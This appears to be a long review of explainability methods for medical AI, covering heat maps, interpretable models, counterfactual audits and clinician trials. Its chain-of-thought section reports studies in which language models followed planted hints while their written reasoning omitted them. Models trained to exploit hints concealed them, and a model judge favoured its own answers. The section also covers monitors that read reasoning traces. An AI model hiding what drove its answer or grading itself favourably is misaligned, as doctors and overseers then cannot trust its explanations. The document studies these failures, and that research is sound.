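Sparse autoencoders do not require anyone to choose concepts in advance, and researchers have begun to apply them to radiology and pathology models. An engineer records a model's internal numbers for many images, perhaps a thousand per image. The autoencoder, a second network, learns to rebuild those numbers from a much longer list of features, under a penalty that leaves only a few features active for any one image. People then look at the images that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature, for example "pacemaker".

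A feature's name is a guess, because a feature that is active in every image with a pacemaker may respond to metal or to bedside X-rays rather than to pacemakers. To find out whether the model relies on the feature, the engineer has to switch it off and see whether the output changes. The rebuilt numbers also differ slightly from the originals, so the list of features may leave out some of what the model computed.

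### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that destroying what a network has learned should change its saliency map. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage.

When the network's weights were randomized, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random, as did maps from a combination of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

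The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. On a chest X-ray, a neat outline of the lungs would look medically meaningful whichever network produced it.

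Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. A viewer could still make out the photographed bird in an Integrated Gradients map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the map's positive and negative values were no longer related to the original ones.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, arguing that the choice of test images confounded the comparison. If an object supplies most of the edges in a photograph, a map may outline it whether or not the network has learned anything. On tasks designed to remove this problem, Guided Backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. This weakens the case for banning particular methods, but it does not justify judging maps by eye. Passing the test also shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map could still misrepresent how the network used them.

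### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) compared seven saliency methods with human experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others marked the same images to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the first group's outlines was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's. In a comparison using single points, Grad-CAM's point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the second group's.

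The networks could classify a finding accurately and still produce a poor map. They recognised tubes and other support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The maps were worst for small or irregular shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution partly caused this, because Grad-CAM's grid measured 14 by 14 cells and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels across, so each cell covered a square about 140 pixels wide. The results varied a lot, however, and Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for two of the ten findings.

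If the match is poor, the network may have used the wrong part of the image and the map showed this accurately, the network may have used the right part and the map was wrong, or both may have failed. Saporta and colleagues point out that the comparison cannot show which of these happened. A hospital could therefore reject a good network because its map was wrong.

Results elsewhere depend heavily on the task. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the tumour in 91% of tests on 912 images. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* studied a network that inferred a patient's sex from a heart tracing, which doctors do not know how to do. The physicians could not identify any meaningful part of the tracing that the network consistently reacted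 to. Comparison with experts cannot test the map in such cases, because the experts don't know where it should point. A doctor interviewed for *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* similarly said that a network need not interpret an image the way doctors do.

### Can a map reveal a mistake?

A doctor looking at a heat map mostly wants to know whether this answer is wrong. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can show that. They trained two networks of different designs on NIH X-rays, then tested them on new NIH patients, patients at Stanford, and patients at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions in total.

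They first confirmed the earlier findings. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test. On the Stanford images, the brightest point fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

The researchers then examined the findings that the networks had reported as present, of which 47% to 66% were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. They tested whether how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, rather than the rest of the picture, could separate correct findings from false ones. For the better network at NIH, the AUC was 0.484, no better than guessing. The network's confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the threshold, gave an AUC of 0.646.

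The map was more informative in Hanoi (0.618), but still less informative than confidence (0.685). In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing by the map was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

Combining the two signals did not help either. Among findings with similar confidence, those with more chest-centred maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi. Adding the map to an error detector tuned at NIH therefore made it worse in Hanoi.

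In one of the two designs, the values in such a map, including the negative ones, add up to the network's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map is the same evidence spread over the picture, so it isn't a second opinion. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a condition the patient doesn't have, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does in a correct detection.

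The study measured only whether a map concentrated on the chest. A map that highlighted the wrong lung would have scored well, so a finer measure might catch more errors. The researchers also did not test whether radiologists could use the maps to spot mistakes.

### Where and not why

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that a heat map shows which part of an image was important to the network but not why. If a map for pneumonia highlights the lower left of the chest, the network may have responded to cloudy lung, to the edge of the heart, or to a texture that no radiologist would notice. A doctor who sees a shadow there may assume the network used it.

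Rudin illustrates the same problem with a photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost identical to the map of the evidence for "flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, so readers don't see the similarity.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, revisit the doubts about reliability and still support explainable AI. Engineers can test a map by covering the area it highlights. If the prediction hardly changes, the map is probably wrong about what mattered. However, covering part of an image raises the problem of unnatural pictures again.

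Sometimes the location a map highlights is enough to expose a shortcut, even without an explanation of why the network uses it. For example, the letters on an X-ray cannot contain signs of COVID-19, so a map that highlights them reveals a shortcut. This works only when the shortcut lies outside the anatomy. If a network detects a chest tube instead of a collapsed lung, the map may highlight the correct side of the chest and give false reassurance.

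The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, explanations can and should be used to audit systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can compare thousands of explanations and test a suspicion with experiments, while a doctor has one explanation for one patient and usually no way to check it.

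### The case for models that need no separate explanation

Rudin prefers to avoid the problem by using models that people can read. She argues that an explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the black box and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient belongs to the other 10%. This is a strong argument against relying on such explanations for individual patients, but a weaker one against using them in an audit, where a summary that is right 90% of the time can still reveal a pattern worth investigating.

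An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them, because it may use different inputs. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. A model might predict arrests from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A second model that used race could imitate those predictions quite well, but it would be wrong as an explanation because the first model did not use race.

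She also argues that complicated models make user errors more likely. COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Hospital software that copies inputs from the record avoids typing errors, but copying can also go wrong, as in the QRISK2 failure.

One readable alternative is the generalised additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It has the form

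log odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

where β₀ is a starting value, each f with one input is a curve, and the terms with two inputs cover selected pairs. To read the model, a doctor finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis of the age curve, notes the height of the curve there, does the same for every other input, and adds up the heights. A flat stretch means that the input makes no difference in that range. A sudden drop at a round number may mark the point at which doctors start treatment.

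For the invented patient with findings A and B, a model of this type that reproduced the table would start from log odds of −2.20, a risk of 10%. It would add 0.81 for A, 0 for B, and a further 0.98 because both are present. The total is −0.41, a risk of 40%. From these terms, the doctor can see that B matters only in combination with A, which the Shapley values of 20 and 10 did not show.

The terms describe the calculation exactly, but they are no more causal than Shapley values. A dozen curves are manageable, but anyone would struggle to keep in mind a hundred curves with many pair terms.

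### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the idea that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off a myth. She reports that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on properly prepared tables of meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

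The pneumonia data support her, provided the readable model is a good one. The generalised additive model slightly outperformed a random forest, but in the 1990s plain logistic regression had done much worse than neural networks on another of the project's datasets. A hospital that compared a black box only with logistic regression could wrongly conclude that an accurate model has to be opaque, when a better readable model would have been as accurate.

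Black-box models for tabular data have also improved since Rudin wrote. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues cite a study in *Nature* in which TabPFN v2, a large pretrained network, outperformed all previous methods on datasets with up to 10,000 rows. Its successor, TabPFN 3, handles up to a million rows. A model that leads across many datasets may not have a useful lead on a particular hospital's data, so each use needs its own comparison. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. That would take little effort for tabular data and would settle many of these arguments.

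For images, the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is harder to judge because people cannot read a calculation that starts from pixels, but developers can restrict a network's structure. *MedicalPatchNet* divides a chest X-ray into patches, classifies each one separately and combines the results, so the contribution of each patch is known exactly. Its AUC on ten common findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. On all 14 findings in the dataset, its AUC was 0.902, compared with the standard network's 0.911, and its average sensitivity was 76.3%, compared with 79.8%.

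The loss in AUC is small, but the network is only slightly easier to interpret. It faithfully shows which parts of the image it used, which Grad-CAM cannot guarantee. Because a neural network still processes each patch, a radiologist cannot tell whether it responded to a tumour or to a texture.

### Auditing skin cancer classifiers

Heat maps are particularly unhelpful for skin images. Su-In Lee, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that the relevant features overlap and differ in texture and tone. A map that highlights a whole mole does not show whether the model relied on its colour or its pattern.

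Lee's group, which had also studied the COVID-19 networks, tried a different approach in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues). They audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions that look like it. For each classifier, the team trained a generator to make two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would call benign and one malignant. The training discouraged any change that did not affect the classifier's output.

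Two dermatologists then examined thousands of these images without being told which version was which. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

In every classifier, the most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which was reassuring because dermatologists also associate dark pigment with melanoma. But one classifier, ModelDerm, treated darker pigment as a sign of a benign lesion in magnified images, which it had never been trained on. The classifiers also responded to features of the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness. The researchers found no dermatological literature that established these as common diagnostic signs.

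The team tested the effect of pinkness directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 images by known amounts and recording each classifier's output. Pinker images looked more benign to the DeepDerm classifier and more malignant to Scanoma, one of the apps, as the generated images had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which runs from 0 to 1. Room lighting could therefore shift the two classifiers' outputs in opposite directions.

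The team could not confirm most of the other features this way, because there is no reliable way to add, for example, an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. The dermatologists could record only differences that they noticed and had words for. They often saw darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions, but the team could not tell from the images whether the classifiers were reacting to skin tone or to lighting. Several developers also declined to share their models, and the team used a 2018 version of ModelDerm because it could not obtain the later one approved in Europe.

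Newer generators produce more realistic images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones. Realistic images are useful because they avoid the black squares that LIME leaves, but they can still contain changes that had no effect on the classifier.

In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, researchers altered images of tumour slides to look more or less like tumours with a certain genetic fault, then showed them to three other classifiers. The classifiers' predictions moved in the intended direction, which is good evidence that the changes were not a quirk of one model. But all three were trained on the same collection of slides, so they could all have learned the same shortcut if the collection contained one.

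## Does a language model's written reasoning explain its medical answer?

Heat maps and Shapley values come from separate programs that probe a model, but a language model can explain its own answer in ordinary sentences. For the woman who became short of breath after a long flight, it might cite her swollen calf and normal temperature, weigh a blood clot against pneumonia, and recommend a scan. Doctors reason aloud much like this. But the model's explanation is another output of the same black box, so its faithfulness needs testing too.

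A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A neural network takes all the text so far as input and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call written reasoning produced this way a chain of thought. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the network processes that reasoning while producing the answer, but an explanation written afterward cannot.

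Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning is not a record of the computation. Billions of calculations produce each token, and only the token appears in the text. The model also processes the question while it writes the answer, so a detail in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The text resembles a colleague's reasoning because the model learned from human writing and developers then trained it to produce orderly steps.

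Users often do not see the model's full reasoning, called the trace. As Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) note in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a product may show a summary written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". A doctor then reads mostly the visible response.

### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
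2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by a letter.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

If a model switches on 40 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of them, its score is 25%. In the other 30 cases, the text gives reasons for the new answer but leaves out what probably caused the switch. (A few switches may be due to chance, since the output varies.)

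Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so more detail does not make an explanation more trustworthy. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

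Young tested 12 models with publicly downloadable weights on 498 general-knowledge and science questions, using the same kinds of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of visible answers. These percentages are rough, because three ways of classifying the same texts gave overall scores up to 12.9 points apart.

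### Hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the wrong hint. Claude's explanations mentioned it in about half of cases, but this did not stop Claude from following it.

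Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it is unsurprising that they sometimes go along with a flat statement. But real records also contain misleading statements. As Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, a mistaken diagnosis can pass from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they then checked whether the visible response mentioned the added sentence.

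| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the false evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (small, open) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| OSS-120B (large, open) | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, resisted false evidence much better than the small model did, but a bare assertion still led it to the wrong option about half the time. It is the newest closed model in these hint experiments, but OpenAI has since released newer models, so current systems may do better or worse.

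A model may have followed a misleading sentence even if its response does not mention it. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 61% of cases where its response did not mention a bare assertion, but in only 2% of cases where it did not mention false evidence. A doctor who reads the response without knowing what was in the prompt cannot tell these two situations apart.

Attributing the assertion to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often, compared with 4 points for attributing it to the patient. If a doctor includes a suspected diagnosis in the question, the model may therefore repeat it with new reasons. Treating that answer as a second opinion would count the doctor's own view twice, much as relying on Epic's sepsis score after ordering antibiotics would.

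### Changing the evidence

Researchers can also remove or alter something the reasoning relies on. Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote the words in the question that supported each step, then blacked out those words and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. The researchers considered this likely but not definitive evidence of unfaithfulness. The inference is weaker because exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A doctor who used all four clues to diagnose Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease, would probably reach the same diagnosis without the silver hair.

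Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed details of questions and examined the answer and the written reasoning. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across edits to age, sex, severity and negation, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same 72.9% of the time.

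Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers are not necessarily mistakes. The written reasoning is stronger evidence of a problem, because reasoning about acute mountain sickness does not explain an answer about the chronic form. However, most of the 14 models were small or old. They were also about as accurate without writing any reasoning, so these questions may not have required it.

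Tests that insert an altered step into the reasoning have another weakness. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which studies medical models that read both images and text, warns that a model may follow whatever text it is given. If so, a changed answer would not show that the model normally depends on its own reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes a more direct test, in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Developers could also train models to pass this test.

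Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a hint can influence a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. They took 40 reasoning traces in which R1-14B chose the hinted wrong answer but never referred to the hint. They cut each trace at many points, attached the opening part to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining tendency towards the wrong answer had to come from the partial trace. The wrong answer typically became as likely as not about a third of the way through the trace when the hint gave false evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it only asserted the answer. The late shift may be partly normal, since the answer may also settle late in ordinary traces, which the researchers did not examine for comparison.

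### What readable reasoning is still good for

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. An explanation can omit one influence and still describe others correctly. For example, a doctor's note can accurately cite a swollen calf as a reason for a diagnosis but leave out a colleague's suggestion. If the suggestion determined the diagnosis, though, the note overstates the importance of the swelling.

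Incomplete reasoning can still help an overseer find bad answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave another language model either a trace or a visible response and had it rate the chance that something other than clinical evidence had influenced the answer. They set the threshold so that this monitor wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers. With a description of typical warning signs, the monitor caught 78% of the corrupted answers from OSS-120B's traces, but at most 32% from any model's visible responses. The 78% is probably an overestimate, since the researchers developed the warning signs from the same data.

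Such a monitor would still raise many false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 answers were corrupted, it would flag about 8 of them along with about 50 clean ones. Hospitals using the leading closed models generally cannot detect corrupted answers even this well, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full reasoning traces.

A doctor can also check the text as an argument, without assuming that it describes how the model reached its answer. If the text states that the patient takes no blood thinners and the record lists warfarin, the doctor has found an error. If it names a disease that the doctor had not considered, the doctor can test for it. However, a correct and sensible argument does not show that the model used it to reach its answer.

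### Reasoning that invites deference

Lack and colleagues worry that doctors will treat the text as more than that. Their paper is a conceptual argument based on earlier research and reports no new experiment. They argue that step-by-step text has features that users associate with a thinking person. To defer to the system, users must also believe that it is more capable than they are, since the ability to think does not qualify someone to calculate a drug dose. Years of "AI versus clinicians" headlines, they say, have encouraged this belief. Users who hold it may let the system's conclusion replace their own weighing of the evidence.

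The text can mislead a clinician by seeming to give the reasons for a decision while drawing attention away from the evidence about the patient. Suppose the breathless woman had a serious bleed last week, but nobody put it in the prompt. A fluent paragraph about flights, calves and blood clots may make blood thinners look well justified, even though it omits the bleed, which matters most to the decision.

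There is little evidence that reasoning text has this effect on doctors. Lack and colleagues cite dermatology experiments in which explanations, including some from language models, made lay people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion. Experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

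Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. The evidence doesn't support going that far, and doctors would lose text in which they could spot a factual error. Lack and colleagues have a stronger argument against relying on faithfulness, which is that a perfectly faithful explanation can describe how a model reached a wrong answer, and a doctor may still accept that answer.

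### Checking the citation instead

If a model recommends a drug and links to a guideline, a doctor can check the recommendation against the guideline even if the model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the particular user and decision.

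Some medical products now do well at citing sources that exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, checked 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for doctors, and found no confirmed fabrications. They did not test whether the sources supported the claims. A review of 11 evaluations, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, reports errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate.

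The sources a language model cites often don't fully support its medical answers. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

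Newer models still often cite too little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models relevant sections of four American heart and diabetes guidelines and asked them to answer 222 questions, supporting every claim with an exact quotation. Software checked the wording of the quotations, and a language model judged whether they fully supported each claim. Its judgements closely matched those of two human annotators. The last column also counts claims that the quotations only partly supported, if a language model found the missing evidence in the same guideline sections.

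| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but not the starting date. Less often, a model extended a recommendation for patients with diabetes to everybody. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claim.

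The researchers had written the questions from the guidelines, which favoured the models. A claim that a guideline fully supports may still be wrong for a particular patient, because the guideline may be out of date or may not account for her other illnesses.

Citations can also encourage misplaced trust. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), assistance from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The study grouped answers by whether they had citation support, so other differences between the answers may explain part of these gaps.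 A citation helps catch wrong advice only if someone checks the source, and an exact quotation beside the claim makes checking quicker.

### Testing a system that varies and changes

An engineer can automatically check whether a link works and whether a quotation matches its source. Checking whether the source supports the answer is harder, but software can split the answer into single claims and compare each with the source, an approach developed in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Engineers can also run the hint experiment on their own system, using mistakes that occur in their hospital's notes. These checks need only query access, but their results are harder to interpret for a language model than for a fixed risk score.

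The same prompt can produce different answers, so one run per test case is not enough. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it, and 20 runs still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). Small changes to the prompt can also change the answer. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) compared cases with repeated clinical evidence and cases with irrelevant text, neither of which added diagnostic information. The model's next response about the diagnosis differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

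A supplier can also change the model after the test. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* notes that commercial web interfaces hide some of the settings and instructions that shape an answer, and that models change quickly. A hospital with only query access can contract for a named version and rerun its tests regularly, but the tests can detect a change only after it has happened.

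Open-ended answers also lack a single correct result to test against. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare answers to doctors' real questions. They measured how much the physicians agreed using kappa, which is 0% when agreement is no better than chance and 100% when it is perfect. Kappa was only 9% for which answer was easier to verify, perhaps partly because most physicians saw the answers without citations. It was between 23% and 38% for accuracy and the other qualities.

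The physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general models, but OpenEvidence had supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute over another study that found the opposite.

Engineers often use language models as judges because physicians' time is expensive. In Feng and colleagues' study, these judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Detailed instructions can make a judge more accurate. *Artificial Authority* describes a GPT-4o judge whose average error, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.20 to 0.62 after its developers added scoring guidelines and examples marked by experts. That test used only 94 sets of questions and answers, so a hospital would need to check such a judge against its own clinicians before using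 it.

Judges can also grade the written reasoning. The method in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* compares a model's steps with those experts consider necessary. A high score means the text contains good medical reasoning, but the model may have reached its answer in another way.

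## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of an algorithm's output may not improve care, because clinicians might ignore it, misread it, or make the same choice they would have made without it. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to give clinicians cases to decide with and without them.

### What a fair experiment compares

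Suppose doctors diagnose pneumonia more accurately with a system that shows a prediction and a heat map than they do alone. The prediction may account for the whole improvement. To measure what the heat map adds, researchers also need to test doctors who see only the prediction.

Studies of explanations also need cases in which the AI is wrong. An explanation that only makes doctors more willing to agree will raise their accuracy when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong. A complete experiment therefore has five conditions: no AI, right advice alone, wrong advice alone, right advice with an explanation, and wrong advice with an explanation.

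Many studies leave out cases or comparisons needed to judge whether explanations help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so its result applies to a system that never makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared their kidney and pregnancy system with a plain summary of the same records. The summary had neither predictions nor explanations, so either could have caused any difference.

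### Trust can rise while accuracy stays the same

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the invented example below, a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses with an AI system that is right 80 times. The doctor then diagnoses 100 similar patients with explanations added.

| | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 64 | 68 |
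| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| All advice followed (out of 100) | 72 | 80 |
| Correct diagnoses (out of 100) | 76 | 76 |
| Doctor's trust in the system (out of 10) | 6 | 8 |

A doctor given an explanation trusts the system more and follows its advice more often, but is no more accurate, because following wrong advice leads to four extra mistakes, which cancel out the four extra correct diagnoses from following right advice.

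The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong, which the researchers usually choose. If the doctor follows right and wrong advice at the rates in the table but the AI is right 90 times out of 100, explanations raise the doctor's accuracy from 78% to 80.5%. If the AI is right only 50 times out of 100, explanations lower the doctor's accuracy from 70% to 62.5%.

A stricter measure counts only the cases in which advice could change the result. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* applies it to 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a language model's answer and its citations. The physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases where only the model was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where only they were right. Both figures would be 100% if reliance were perfect. The physicians corrected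 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, participants relied on the advice more appropriately, but only because they accepted more of the correct advice. The paper warns against reading this improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

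### When the advice is mostly right

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tested unusually detailed explanations. Their system looked for features that dermatologists already use, such as white lines or black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. Its explanation named these features and outlined them on the image. Clinicians first diagnosed images without help from the system, then with its diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation.

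In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the AI's predictions.

The table shows these results alongside two others. One comes from a study of brain scans described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, and the other from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. The studies measured accuracy differently, so figures can be compared only within a row.

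| Task | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or harmless mole, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Respiratory failure, 457 clinicians | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Brain MRI, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Lung lesions, radiologists | – | 79.1% | 83.8% |

In the first three rows, most of the improvement came from the prediction. The explanation added about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant for melanoma or the brain scans.

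The lung study is the exception, with accuracy 4.7 points higher when radiologists saw explanations (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3), a gain unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists detected 90.4% of disease both with and without explanations. Since the study's accuracy measure averages performance on diseased and healthy images, the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy images with explanations and 68% without. Explanations may be more useful for a task like this because a radiologist who is shown the location of a supposed lesion can check whether it is there.

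The dermatology study closely resembles the invented example. Explanations increased clinicians' trust in the system by 17.5% and confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but accuracy hardly changed. The clinicians had already seen the same images with the AI's diagnosis, so familiarity may have contributed to both increases. Their trust was nearly the same whether the system's displayed certainty was high (6.95) or low (6.96). Clinicians in Toronto had asked for certainty scores, but these dermatologists don't seem to have used them to decide when to trust the system.

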